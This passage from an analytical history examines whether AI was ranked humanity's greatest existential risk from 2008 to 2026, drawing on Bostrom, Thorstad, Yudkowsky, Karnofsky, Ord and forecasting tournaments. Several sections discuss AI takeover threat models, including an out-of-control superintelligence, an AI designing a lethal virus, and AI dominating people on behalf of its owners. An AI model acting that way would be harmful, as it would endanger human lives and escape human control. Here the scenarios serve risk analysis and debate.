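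Bostrom's practical advice is also general. He suggests the most cost-effective step may be to pay for research on a wide range of existential risks. The FAQ gives two examples of direct action, tracking asteroids and stocking an underground refuge. It lists plagues, nuclear winters, volcanic eruptions and other disasters that the refuge is meant to help people survive, but does not list AI. The section on how to help tilts slightly towards AI, because the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is the only organization recommended there that Bostrom describes as working on a single hazard.

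To show how neglected the subject was, Bostrom counted papers in Scopus, a database of academic publications, in August 2012. He found fewer on human extinction than on dung beetles, *Star Trek* or zinc oxalate, a chemical compound. But a search for "human extinction" misses research on pandemics or nuclear war that does not use the phrase. Bostrom also did not count papers on AI or any other single hazard, so the comparison can't show that AI was more neglected than other hazards.

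### Does the argument rely on tiny probabilities?

Many people find it absurd that a reduction in risk too small to notice could matter more than saving a billion people. A critic quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) objected that such arguments give a false impression of precision by attaching numbers to mere beliefs. If someone can justify almost anything by multiplying a made-up probability by an enormous benefit, the method looks unreliable. Philosophers call this worry fanaticism. Bostrom acknowledges in a note that how to treat extremely small chances is an important unresolved problem for theories of this kind, and he doesn't try to solve it.

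The tiny numbers in Bostrom's examples are reductions in risk, though, and the risk itself is not tiny if the estimates of 10 to 20 percent are anywhere near right. An international programme might reduce it by one percentage point, which would save, on average, 70 million of the 7 billion people alive in 2013, not counting anyone born later. The objection applies most strongly to a single donor or researcher who can hope to make only a minute difference, and less to the claim that governments should take extinction seriously.

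### What if the danger never ends?

Bostrom's calculation also assumes that if humanity escapes catastrophe now, it will survive for a billion years. Thorstad objects that existential risks recur. To have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving a billion years, humanity would need to keep the risk to about two in a million per century. That is about a hundred thousand times lower than the 20 percent at the top of Bostrom's range.

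Thorstad works out the consequences in *High risk, low reward*. Suppose each century has the same risk of extinction, r, and contains v lives. Lowering this century's risk by f then saves an average of f × v ÷ r lives. In Bostrom's example of people on Earth, v is a billion and f is 10⁻⁸.

| Risk of extinction | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|
| 20% in every century | 50 |
| 1% in every century | 1,000 |
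| 0.1% in every century | 10,000 |
| None after this century | 100 million |

The more dangerous the world is in every century, the less a given reduction in this century's risk is worth, because a later disaster is likely to destroy the future anyway. This doesn't help to rank AI either, since the formula depends on the total risk, and a reduction counts the same whichever hazard it comes from.

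Bostrom's conclusion can still hold if the present is unusually dangerous and the risk will soon fall to a very low level. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan. If the risk is 20 percent per century during the dangerous period and 0.01 percent per century afterwards, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 160 centuries of human life when the danger lasts two centuries, but only three centuries of human life when it lasts twenty.

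Bostrom gives some reasons to expect such a fall. Once people live in many self-sustaining space colonies, a disaster on one planet can't kill everyone. A mature civilization would also have fewer dangerous technologies left to discover and would be better at foreseeing trouble. But these reasons apply to a civilization that is already mature, and they don't show that the fall will happen soon. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, finds that the arguments that don't appeal to AI are too weak to support the hypothesis. He leaves open the argument that a superintelligence could end the dangerous period by managing the other risks. If that is the best hope of a safe future, the enormous value of preventing a pandemic depends partly on AI going well later, so AI matters for a reason beyond the size of the future.

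*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* replies that nobody can be nearly certain that the risk will stay high. Someone who gives the last row of the table a 1 percent chance should still expect a 10⁻⁸ reduction in the risk to save about a million lives. This is a good answer to anyone who treats Thorstad's model as certain, but it brings back the worry about fanaticism, because almost all the value now comes from a possibility that the person considers very unlikely.

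Thorstad also doubts that there will be so many people. If birth rates settle at about 1.66 children per woman, as some demographers expect, at most 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. Reducing existential risk by 10⁻⁸ would then save at most about 300 of them. Forecasts of birth rates over thousands of years are very uncertain, as Thorstad acknowledges, but the number of people the Earth could support is not a forecast of how many it will.

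### Do possible people count?

Bostrom assumes that bringing a happy person into existence is worth as much as saving a similar life. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) attributes the astronomical stakes in this and several later arguments mainly to the number of individuals who might exist. Some philosophers think that creating extra happy people is morally neutral, and on that view nearly all of the 10¹⁶ lives would be left out of the calculation. Bostrom cites James Lenman, who argued that it hardly matters when humankind goes extinct, as long as it isn't too soon.

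Bostrom replies that several other moral views also oppose extinction. The philosopher Robert Adams regards humanity's future as a vast shared project that people owe some loyalty to. People may also have a duty to pass on what their ancestors left them, and most of the world's population would probably support preventing extinction if they thought it over. These are good reasons to care, but they don't make extinction a million times worse than a war that kills 99 percent of people. In the FAQ, Bostrom concedes there is no consensus on these questions, and says the right answer may be to both help people now and reduce existential risk.

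This dispute can change where AI ranks. If only the 7 billion people alive in 2013 count, and the medians of the 2008 survey are treated as one person's estimates, war ranks above AI. War had a 4 percent chance of killing everyone and a further 26 percent chance of killing at least a billion people, for a total of at least 540 million expected deaths. AI had a 5 percent chance of killing everyone and almost no further chance of killing at least a billion, for a total of 350 million. If the 10¹⁶ future lives count too, a billion deaths that humanity could recover from hardly affect the total, and AI ranks above war by five to four. Engineered disease ranks below AI either way, because its estimated chance of causing extinction was lower.

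## Who did rank AI first in these years, and by what comparison?

Between 2008 and 2013, very few people ranked AI first in writing. Most of them worked for the Singularity Institute or took part in LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded. They usually compared AI with one other hazard or with none.

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute, came closest to an unqualified ranking. In a 2012 question-and-answer session on Reddit, someone asked him whether a theory of Friendly AI was the most important problem facing humanity and, if not, what was. He replied, "Yes, Friendly AI is the world's most important research problem", and included with it related strategic research, such as the work at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

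He named no runner-up and gave no probabilities. He was also ranking research problems, and a problem can deserve attention mainly because hardly anyone works on it. By his count, fewer than ten people were working on Friendly AI, even after adding up those who gave it a small part of their time.

Muehlhauser compared AI with a particular danger only when someone asked how afraid of nanobots to be. He was "more worried about the potential dangers of superhuman AI", because he expected self-copying nanobots to arrive later and doubted that they could do catastrophic damage without such an AI, while the AI could do plenty of damage without nanobots. He added that he expected his opinions to change. AI and nanotech weapons had tied for first as causes of extinction in the 2008 Oxford survey, and his reasons could justify ranking AI above nanotech weapons. They don't justify ranking it above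 nuclear war or engineered disease, since neither requires superhuman AI.

### First in time: Yudkowsky's chapter of 2008

In his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) had already put AI first in another sense, as the technology to develop before advanced nanotechnology. He thought the order should depend on whether success with one technology would help with the other, and that it had little to do with how difficult either danger was. A safe superintelligence could help people control nanotechnology. Nanotechnology might supply very powerful computers, which would make AI easier to build but not easier to build safely.

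He then extended the argument to other hazards. Because "a success on Friendly AI should help solve nearly any other problem", he thought that, other things being equal, people should face AI before any dangerous technology that makes AI neither easier nor harder. Bostrom had reasoned the same way about nanotechnology in 2002, in the paper that ranked superintelligence only fourth. Both men were arguing about the order in which humanity should face these dangers, not about which is most likely to kill everyone.

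### The institute's case in 2010

Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) did not compare AI with any other hazard in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a short paper for newcomers. They admitted that nobody could be confident of human-level AI within a few decades, and asked only that people allow for the possibility. They mentioned nuclear weapons as a problem that a smarter-than-human AI might help to solve. They recommended Bostrom's 2002 paper, which places superintelligence fourth, for an overview of what else could cause extinction. The cost-benefit analyses they invited were of ways to reduce the risk from AI.

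The institute's mission statement called AI an "urgent challenge" and mentioned no other hazard. In *Other Existential Risks* (August 2010), a LessWrong contributor took the institute to mean that working on AI was the best way for an organisation with its resources to prevent an existential catastrophe. The contributor wrote that any argument for this had to compare in numbers what the same effort would achieve against AI and against other dangers. The contributor knew of no such comparison and asked the institute to publish one if it existed.

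The contributor also warned against settling the question by deferring to clever people. Mikhail Gromov, a mathematician who won the Abel Prize, had said that the Earth would run out of basic resources in about fifty years and that everything might then come to an end very quickly. Anyone who ranked risks by how brilliant their believers were might have to rank shortages of soil and water above AI. The contributor concluded that nobody yet knew enough to say which risk deserved priority, and that the best response was to learn more about all of them.

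### Tallinn, Bostrom and the press

Jaan Tallinn, another likely candidate, seems not to have ranked hazards explicitly in public. At the institute's 2011 summit in New York he used an example from nuclear war, the story of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 refused to believe a false alarm of an American missile attack. His well-known remark about AI accidents compared them with cancer and heart disease.

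io9's *Are we underestimating the risk of human extinction?* reprints part of a 2012 interview with The Atlantic in which Bostrom says that the biggest existential risks relate to future technologies. He gives machine intelligence, molecular nanotechnology and synthetic biology as examples, but again doesn't rank them. He says the first two might lead to new kinds of weapons, and he doesn't describe a machine that pursues goals of its own.

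Bostrom's choice of work is better evidence of his priorities. In *Omens*, a February 2013 article in Aeon magazine, Andersen reported that Bostrom had begun a survey of near-term existential risks early in 2012. The chapter on AI grew so long that he took it out and used it to start a separate book. This suggests he thought AI was the most rewarding subject to write about, though an author can also write at length about a danger because others have written little about it.

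Andersen wrote that nuclear weapons would not be the most dangerous technology humanity invents, but he did not name the one that would be. io9's summary of his article, *Is artificial intelligence more of a threat to humanity than an asteroid*, gave a much plainer ranking, saying that Bostrom and his colleagues considered AI "a much more deadly threat" than asteroids, global warming or nuclear war. This journalist's paraphrase leaves out nanotechnology and engineered disease, the two dangers Bostrom usually named beside AI. A reader would still have come away with a ranking that Bostrom had not given in either interview.

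### Is AI more probable than the other dangers?

The 2010 post covered most of the reasons people gave for putting AI first. One was that superintelligence would probably arrive soon. Yudkowsky had said people would build it "in one to ten decades and probably on the lower side of that". The contributor accepted that this would justify the institute's priorities if true, but had seen no detailed argument for it.

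Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute wrote in a comment that the time left until 2100 was about one and a half times as long as the whole history of AI research. He added that computing hardware was improving predictably, which would let researchers run more experiments, reward anyone who found a use for programs that needed a lot of computing, and draw money and people into the industry. Brain imaging was also improving quickly, he wrote, and might reveal how the brain works. AI's progress since 2010 has supported Shulman's reasoning far more than the contributor's doubts.

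But Shulman's reasons concern only AI. Ranking it above engineered disease would also have required asking how fast biology was advancing, and around 2010 the cost of reading DNA was falling faster than the cost of computing. Muehlhauser's forecast doesn't make that comparison either. He thought superhuman AI was most likely to arrive around 2060, assuming no other existential catastrophe happened first.

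The contributor may also have conceded too much. Someone who expected superintelligence by 2050 but thought it would very probably be harmless could still worry more about disease.

### Would other disasters leave survivors?

The claim that other disasters would leave survivors compares hazards, and it is best supported for nuclear war. Andersen wrote that the remaining weapons could burn every densely populated area on Earth but could not reach every human being. To cause extinction, a war would have to put so much soot into the upper atmosphere that crops failed worldwide. He doubted this would happen, because the Kuwaiti oil fires burned for ten months, at six million barrels a day, and little of their smoke rose that high. Burning oil wells are an imperfect model for burning cities, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

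The LessWrong contributor objected that a disaster with survivors can still be existential if it permanently prevents a much better future. The disagreement is then about whether civilisation would recover. Bostrom told Andersen that even if civilisation took 100,000 years to rebuild, the delay would be brief on a cosmic timescale, though he mentioned the concern that people were using up the fuels a new civilisation would need to get started. Someone who shares his optimism about recovery has good reason to rank AI above nuclear war as an existential risk.

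Engineered disease is harder to dismiss in this way, partly because Muehlhauser used it in his own example of an attack by AI. He told his Reddit audience that a superhuman AI might design an airborne virus that killed almost everyone it infected, leaving no time to resist. If such a virus is possible, people might eventually design it too. A superintelligence could also hunt down survivors or prepare a second virus, but a group of people with the same weapon would still threaten extinction.

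A catastrophe caused by AI might also leave survivors. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist who debated Muehlhauser in 2012, worried less about a machine that misunderstood human values than about one that served its rich and powerful owners perfectly and dominated everyone else for their benefit. Such a future could be an existential catastrophe if it became permanent, but most people would survive its beginning. If Hibbard was right about which outcome was more likely, AI is more like nuclear war in leaving survivors than the institute supposed.

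### Was AI the most neglected danger?

Some LessWrong participants thought people should work on AI because the risks from advanced technology received less attention than other existential risks. The contributor replied that every existential risk received very little attention, and that a danger might be neglected because nothing could be done about it.

Shulman gave a more careful version of the argument. People rarely spend money specifically to prevent extinction, but they spend a great deal to prevent smaller disasters of the same kind. Governments pay for research on dangerous germs because an ordinary outbreak could kill thousands, and they try to prevent nuclear war because it would kill millions even without a nuclear winter. Some of that work also reduces the risk of extinction. AI had caused no comparable disasters by 2010, so there was little of this indirect protection against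 it. Shulman did see the beginnings of some in the new field of machine ethics, which had become more active with the arrival of military drones.

This is a real comparison between hazards, and it gives a reason for the difference in attention. It can also matter more than the probabilities. Suppose that every doubling of the number of researchers removes the same amount of risk, whichever field they work in. One more researcher then removes a hundred times as much risk in a field of ten people as in a field of a thousand. AI could therefore be the better choice for a new researcher even if it were ten times less likely than disease to kill everyone.

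The calculation assumes that the first few researchers can make progress, which the contributor doubted. The ranking it supports is also temporary, because each new researcher makes the field less neglected. It is a good argument for putting the next person or dollar into AI, but it doesn't show that AI is the greatest danger.

### Does AI allow no second attempt?

Yudkowsky described what he called a first-mover effect. If the first machine to pass some threshold of intelligence quickly becomes powerful enough to decide the future, its makers have to give it safe goals at the first attempt, before anyone less careful builds one. He contrasted this with strategies that need most people to cooperate, such as a law that most AI researchers obey. Those strategies work only if the few who don't cooperate can't cause a global catastrophe.

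Any disaster that kills everyone rules out a second attempt, but AI would also give people less chance to practise than other dangers do. People learn from small outbreaks of disease and small wars, whereas a machine that improved very suddenly might be harmless one month and unstoppable the next. The comparison therefore depends on a sudden jump in ability. Yudkowsky thought such jumps likely but said he couldn't calculate them precisely, and he wanted a strategy that would do no harm if they never came.

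One LessWrong participant turned this into an explicit ranking, arguing that a superhuman intelligence was the greatest existential risk because it was the only one that people, by definition, could not stop once it was out of control. Someone replied that the same reasoning would apply to hostile aliens, who might be hiding from us. This is a good objection, because a danger that nobody could stop may still be very unlikely. The participant had described how bad a hostile superintelligence would be without showing that it was the greatest risk.

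### Would safe AI remove the other dangers?

The most distinctive argument for putting AI first is that safe AI would deal with the other risks. A safe superintelligence might prevent both plagues and nuclear wars, whereas a vaccine against every engineered disease would not make a superintelligence safe. Some LessWrong participants added that humanity would eventually have to solve Friendly AI whatever else it did, so it might as well start there.

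The contributor agreed that such a machine would be very desirable, but replied that it might be so far off that people would first have to survive the other dangers without its help. A simple model shows how much depends on the date. Suppose that all other hazards together carry a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year until superintelligence arrives, that the machine then has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, and that if it doesn't, it removes every other risk. If it arrives after T years, humanity's chance of surviving is

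0.999ᵀ × 0.8.

The figures are only illustrative. The table shows what happens if people halve the risk from AI to 10 percent, or halve the yearly risk from everything else to 0.05 percent.

| Years until superintelligence | Chance of survival | If people halve the risk from AI | If people halve the other risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 76% | 86% | 78% |
| 100 | 72% | 81% | 76% |
| 300 | 59% | 67% | 69% |

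Reducing the danger from AI helps about five times as much as reducing the other dangers if superintelligence is fifty years away, but slightly less if it is three hundred years away, because humanity would first have to survive the other dangers for three centuries. The argument is therefore much stronger for someone who expects superintelligence soon, and even then it assumes that the two reductions are equally difficult.

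It also depends on the machine being able and willing to act as a guardian. Preventing every nuclear war or home-made plague would take enormous power over what people do, and that same power makes a superintelligence dangerous if its goals are wrong. One LessWrong participant concluded that society should put resources into developing intelligent machines, so that humanity could leave its vulnerable position as soon as possible. The institute would not have welcomed this conclusion. Muehlhauser thought that such research was already outpacing work on safety.

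### Disagreement at Oxford

Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) agreed that AI ranked near the top of the list of existential risks but disagreed about how far it stood above the others. One of them wrote on LessWrong that they were more worried about AI than most of their FHI colleagues, and about as worried as the people at the Singularity Institute. FHI was also studying nuclear war, synthetic biology, nanotechnology, pandemics and social collapse. Most of its members did not accept that AI would inevitably improve itself explosively and take over.

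They preferred to estimate the danger in steps, such as whether AI was possible this century, whether an intelligence explosion would follow, and whether it would end in disaster. According to the researcher, who was recalling the figures from memory, they gave each step a probability between 20 and 80 percent, and the product came to 10 to 20 percent. With three steps, the answer can lie anywhere from

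0.2³ = 0.8% to 0.8³ ≈ 51%.

The low end is below the 2008 survey's 2 percent estimate for extinction through an engineered pandemic, and the high end is far above every extinction estimate in that survey. Breaking the question into steps makes a person's assumptions easier to see, but it doesn't narrow the answer much when each step is so uncertain.

If the researcher also accepted the 10 to 20 percent that Bostrom reported in 2013 for all existential risks together, AI would account for most of the danger, and they would in effect have ranked it first. They did not explicitly rank it first, but they denied having said that anything else worried them more. They rejected the belief that AI outweighed everything else. Bostrom was more cautious still in his public FAQ, where he wrote that researchers had barely studied existential risks and so knew little about how big each one was or how one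 affected another.

### Karnofsky's objections

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) that AI brought enormous risks and benefits, and that it was a shame so many people laughed the subject off. But he wasn't convinced that giving money to the Singularity Institute would reduce the danger, and he did not think it was a good choice for donors.

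In the comments he explained that people jumped too quickly from the importance of existential risk to the conclusion that charities working on it were the best to support. Most of the arguments he heard seemed to him "non-contingent", meaning they would sound equally good whatever the facts were and whoever was asking for the money. This is a fair criticism of the point about second attempts, which is true of every cause of extinction. It applies less to Shulman's point about neglect, which would fail if thousands of people were already working on AI safety.

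Karnofsky also feared falling for Pascal's Mugging, in which a stranger promises an unimaginably large reward for a small sum, and the victim pays because no probability seems low enough to justify refusing. The philosopher Nick Beckstead replied that small probabilities are often worth acting on. In some American states, a voter has roughly a one in ten million chance of deciding a presidential election, and voting can still be sensible. An effort with the same chance of cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would reduce the risk by one in a billion on average. With 7 billion people alive, that is equivalent to saving seven lives, not counting anyone born later.

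Beckstead thought a lifetime of well-chosen donations could plausibly achieve this. Karnofsky answered that he would gladly pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the figure. He had no such figure for the institute's projects, and could not comfortably put their chance of success above any threshold. He still held this view in January 2012. He added that people at the institute had first seemed to imply that it couldn't use more money, and had later implied that it could, but had not explained how.

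He set out his criticisms at length that May in "Thoughts on the Singularity Institute", posted on LessWrong. He argued that the institute had overlooked the difference between an agent, which acts on its own conclusions, and a tool, which shows its conclusions to people and lets them decide. Map software, for example, suggests a route but doesn't drive the car. He considered even a machine with supposedly Friendly goals extremely dangerous, because its designers could easily have made a mistake. He thought the institute's scenario required too many things to be true at once, and that the organisation had few impressive achievements or endorsements.

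Yudkowsky replied that people might be unable to check the plans a very powerful tool proposed, so its designers would need much the same expertise as the designers of a Friendly AI. Muehlhauser, answering for the organisation, accepted many of the criticisms of how it had been run and described what it had since improved. Later events have at least partly supported Yudkowsky's view of tools, because companies soon turned question-answering models into agents that act for their users.

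Karnofsky questioned how much a particular institute could reduce the risk from AI, which matters to a donor as much as the size of the risk does. He did not put another hazard above AI. Funding the institute could have been a poor use of money even if it was right about the danger. The contributor who had criticised the institute in 2010 thought that it changed a good deal afterwards, and added a note to the post in 2014 saying that the criticisms no longer applied.

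### Interests and selection

Most of the people who ranked AI first also worked on it or raised money for it. On the web page for his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky acknowledges the institute's support for his work. Muehlhauser told his Reddit audience several times that the institute needed money to hire researchers, once in the same answer where he called Friendly AI the world's most important research problem. Their rankings were therefore not independent assessments, so a donor had good reason to look for a second opinion.

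They may still have been sincere. People who believe a danger is the greatest are likely to work on it, so the belief may have come before the job. Yudkowsky wrote that he had considered working on enhancing human intelligence at the start of his career, but chose AI because he expected enhancement to come too late. Tallinn was one of the institute's largest donors, so his concern cost him money. When someone suggested the armed forces as a source of funding, Muehlhauser objected that persuading them might set off an arms race with China and leave less time for work on safety.

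Selection may have influenced the rankings even if everyone was honest. The Oxford researcher who worried most about AI had joined the institute because of AI, while colleagues had come through other subjects. The researcher suspected that this had biased their own estimate, and concluded that AI was probably less risky than it felt. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) noted a similar problem with the alarming figures in books on human extinction, since people who think the threats are severe are more likely to write such books. The same caution applies to specialists who warn about engineered diseases or nuclear war.

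The 2008 Oxford survey comes closest to a check on this bias because it polled participants at a conference that was mostly about dangers other than AI, though they had all chosen to spend four days discussing catastrophes.

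## Did AI move to the top afterwards, and did these publications cause it?

AI tied for first place among the causes of extinction in the 2008 Oxford survey, two years before Chalmers's paper. It has since moved clearly ahead in several numerical rankings, the best known from 2020. By then, other developments could explain the change. Bostrom had published a bestselling book on the subject, AI had advanced a great deal, and rich donors had begun to pay for research on its dangers.

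### Ord's ranking of 2020

In his book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord, a philosopher who worked with Bostrom at the Future of Humanity Institute, estimated the chance that each major hazard would cause an existential catastrophe within a century. He put AI at one in ten and considered it the biggest risk to humanity's future, as AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) reported. He put engineered pandemics at one in 30, nuclear war at one in 1,000, and all the risks together at about one in six.

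Earlier figures had been less clear. In *12 Risks That Threaten Human Civilisation* (2015), a report for the Global Challenges Foundation, Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong put the risk from AI at 0 to 10 percent. The top of that range was far above their figure for any other hazard. According to BioEdge's *Eve of Destruction?*, a later report from the same foundation, probably from 2016, listed natural pandemics, engineered pandemics and nuclear war among the most serious and likely threats of the next five years.

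Ord warned readers not to take his estimates as precise. He meant them "to show the right order of magnitude" (quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*). His estimate for AI is two orders of magnitude higher than his estimate for nuclear war, so AI still ranks higher even if the estimates are only that precise. But it is only three times his estimate for engineered pandemics, or about half an order of magnitude, so by Ord's own standard the ranking of those two could easily be reversed.

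Respondents to the 2008 survey rated AI five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction, and two and a half times as likely as an engineered pandemic. In Ord's list, the ratios are 100 and three. The comparison is rough because Ord also counted catastrophes that people survive, but AI's lead over engineered pandemics grew little in twelve years. AI ranked first alone mainly because Ord did not separately list nanotech weapons, which had tied with AI in 2008.

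### The Persuasion Tournament of 2022

Ord's figures were one person's judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* presents the results of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The institute recruited 80 experts in relevant fields and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to two years. Participants made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them, and the organisers gave prizes for well-argued explanations. Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, so the organisers also rewarded people for correctly predicting what other participants would say.

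A "catastrophe" meant that more than 10 percent of humanity died within five years. "Extinction" included any outcome with fewer than 5,000 survivors. The table shows the superforecasters' median answers beside Ord's estimates. Both come from a summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute.

| Hazard | Catastrophe by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2030 | Extinction by 2100 | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 |
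|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.01% | 2.13% | 0.0001% | 0.38% | 10% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.5% | 4% | 0.001% | 0.074% | 0.1% |
| Engineered pathogens | no figure | 0.8% | no figure | 0.01% | 3.3% |
| Natural pathogens | no figure | 1% | no figure | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| All causes | 0.85% | 9.05% | 0.01% | 1% | 16.7% |

The superforecasters thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction by 2100. But they thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely to cause a catastrophe by then, and ten times as likely to cause extinction by 2030. By 2050, their median estimate of extinction risk was higher for AI, at 0.03 percent compared with 0.01 percent for nuclear weapons. They therefore ranked AI first because of what it might become, and because they thought an AI catastrophe was more likely to leave no survivors. Extinction made up roughly 18 percent of the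 catastrophe risk they assigned to AI, compared with 2 percent for nuclear weapons.

Hadshar writes that Ord and the superforecasters agreed on the ratios between AI, nuclear and natural risks, though not on their size. This overstates their agreement, since Ord rated the risk from AI 100 times higher than the risk from nuclear war. They disagreed even more about disease. Ord thought engineered pandemics were about 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war, while the superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were seven times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction. Both ranked AI first but agreed on little else in the ranking. The superforecasters' figures for pathogens come from a single survey after the tournament, because the institute's funders worried that a long discussion might spread dangerous information.

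The AI experts gave much higher figures than the superforecasters, with a median of 12 percent for an AI catastrophe by 2100 and 3 percent for extinction. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute announcement puts the experts' figure for extinction from nuclear weapons at 0.55 percent. Extinction from AI would then be five to six times as likely as extinction from nuclear weapons, which is close to the superforecasters' ratio. The two groups disagreed far more about how dangerous the century is than about whether AI or nuclear weapons was more likely to end humanity. However, the experts' ratio may compare the answers of different people, because specialists in AI rated AI and specialists in nuclear weapons seem to have rated nuclear weapons.

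### How far to trust the tournament

According to a passage from the report quoted in the same discussion, about 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruist meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Many effective altruists were already worried about AI, so this probably raised the experts' estimates. It is a weaker explanation for why AI ranked first among extinction risks, because the superforecasters also ranked it first.

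The size of the estimates is much less reliable than their order. When the institute asked members of the public about extinction in odds instead of percentages, their answers were about a million times lower. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among the participants, who had more practice with probabilities, but nobody had tested this. If the effect were alike for all the hazards, it could change every figure in the table without changing their order.

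*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the results, reports that four months of discussion barely changed either side's views. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried other people were. Karger and colleagues think people may have looked for evidence that confirmed their views, since nobody would soon prove them wrong. That could also apply to the sceptics.

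The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptical group at 0.12 percent. Even the sceptics' figure is slightly higher than Ord's estimate for nuclear war, so someone who accepted both estimates could still rank AI above nuclear war.

Hadshar reports that when both groups in the tournament were asked to divide an extra $10,000 and 100 new researchers among the hazards, they gave AI the largest share of each. After the tournament, the organisers asked them to divide $50 billion in a world that was not yet spending anything on these hazards, and the superforecasters gave nuclear risk the most. They apparently thought AI should get any extra money because so little had been spent on it, much as Shulman had argued in 2010.

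### Estimates since 2023

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a statement that set AI beside pandemics and nuclear war without ranking them. Signatories included Chalmers, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The headline of the press release went a little further and called the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", but it didn't rank AI as the greater danger either.

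The most recent direct comparison is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which surveyed experts, superforecasters and the public in May and June of that year about catastrophes that kill more than 10 percent of humanity. The survey used two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

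| Median expert forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| AI's share of all catastrophic risk this century | about 30% | 67% |

If AI accounts for 67 percent of the risk, it must rank first, since everything else makes up only a third, but at 30 percent another risk could be larger. In the 2022 tournament, AI made up about 24 percent of the superforecasters' total and nuclear weapons about 44 percent. AI has since progressed well beyond the slow scenario in mental work, but the rapid scenario also requires machines to match people at physical tasks.

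Some experts attributed a large share of the risk to AI because they could hardly imagine a catastrophe in which it played no part. Others considered the remaining dangers substantial risks in their own right. The disagreement is partly about how to classify catastrophes with more than one cause. If a state used AI to plan a nuclear attack, one person might count the deaths under AI and another under nuclear war.

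Outside the study of extinction, AI often ranks lower. In the survey for the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), people in business, government, universities and other fields ranked harmful outcomes of AI thirtieth in severity over two years and fifth over ten. Their ten-year ranking put extreme weather first, followed by biodiversity loss, changes to the Earth's systems, and misinformation. The survey listed misinformation and cyber attacks separately, so some of the harm AI might do is in other categories. It also had no question about what could kill everyone, so the rankings are compatible with Ord's view.

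The AI researcher Yann LeCun disagrees with Ord. In Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), he calls any figure a wild guess but considers doom from AI "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Roman Yampolskiy, who studies AI safety, puts the probability of doom at 99.99 percent. Axios notes that people use "doom" to mean different things, from extinction to a loss of control over society, but that can hardly explain such a wide gap.

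Other recent surveys compare AI's dangers only with one another. The University of Queensland (2026) reported that experts considered 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10 percent likely to lead to catastrophe if nobody acted over the next five years. But any loss of over $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, and the experts did not rate pandemics or war on the same scale.

### What the dates rule out

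None of the four publications can have caused AI's first rise to the top, because AI was already there in the 2008 survey, which came before all of them. At most, they helped AI keep its place or pull ahead of other risks, or spread concern about it beyond a small circle.

The dates also limit how much of AI's rise recent language models can explain. The tournament's forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Ord's book came out even earlier, and he later said in a talk that he had to finish the text long before publication. So specialists and superforecasters ranked AI as the top extinction risk before most of the public had used a chatbot. But the 2023 statement appeared six months after ChatGPT, and both Hinton and Bengio have said that the abilities of language models increased their alarm.

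The order of events between 2013 and 2020 is much weaker evidence of cause, because everything that might have raised AI's rank was happening at the same time.

### What the four publications can explain

Price and Tallinn recommended Chalmers's paper, and Chalmers became an adviser to their centre. But Price had come to the subject through Tallinn, who was already worried, and few of those who responded to the paper in print thought an intelligence explosion likely. The paper made the subject easier to discuss in a philosophy department, but there is little sign that it changed how anyone ranked existential risks.

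The fullest history of the field, Beard and Torres's *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (2024), gives little evidence that these publications had a larger role. It discusses Yudkowsky and Kurzweil in explaining the origins of the concern with superintelligence, but the main text of its account of those years mentions neither Chalmers's paper nor the Singularity Institute's two chapters.

They do cite Bostrom's 2013 paper, using its count of papers on dung beetles as evidence of neglect and its calculation about digital minds as an example of reasoning that effective altruists tend to repeat uncritically. This fits the paper's argument, which gave people a reason to put existential risk above causes such as global poverty, but not to put AI above disease. Readers who already thought AI was the most likely cause of extinction could conclude that it mattered more than almost anything else.

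The Cambridge centre had the clearest institutional effects. In 2016 Price became academic director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a separate Cambridge centre devoted to AI. Tallinn had by then helped found the Future of Life Institute in the United States, which also made AI its main concern.

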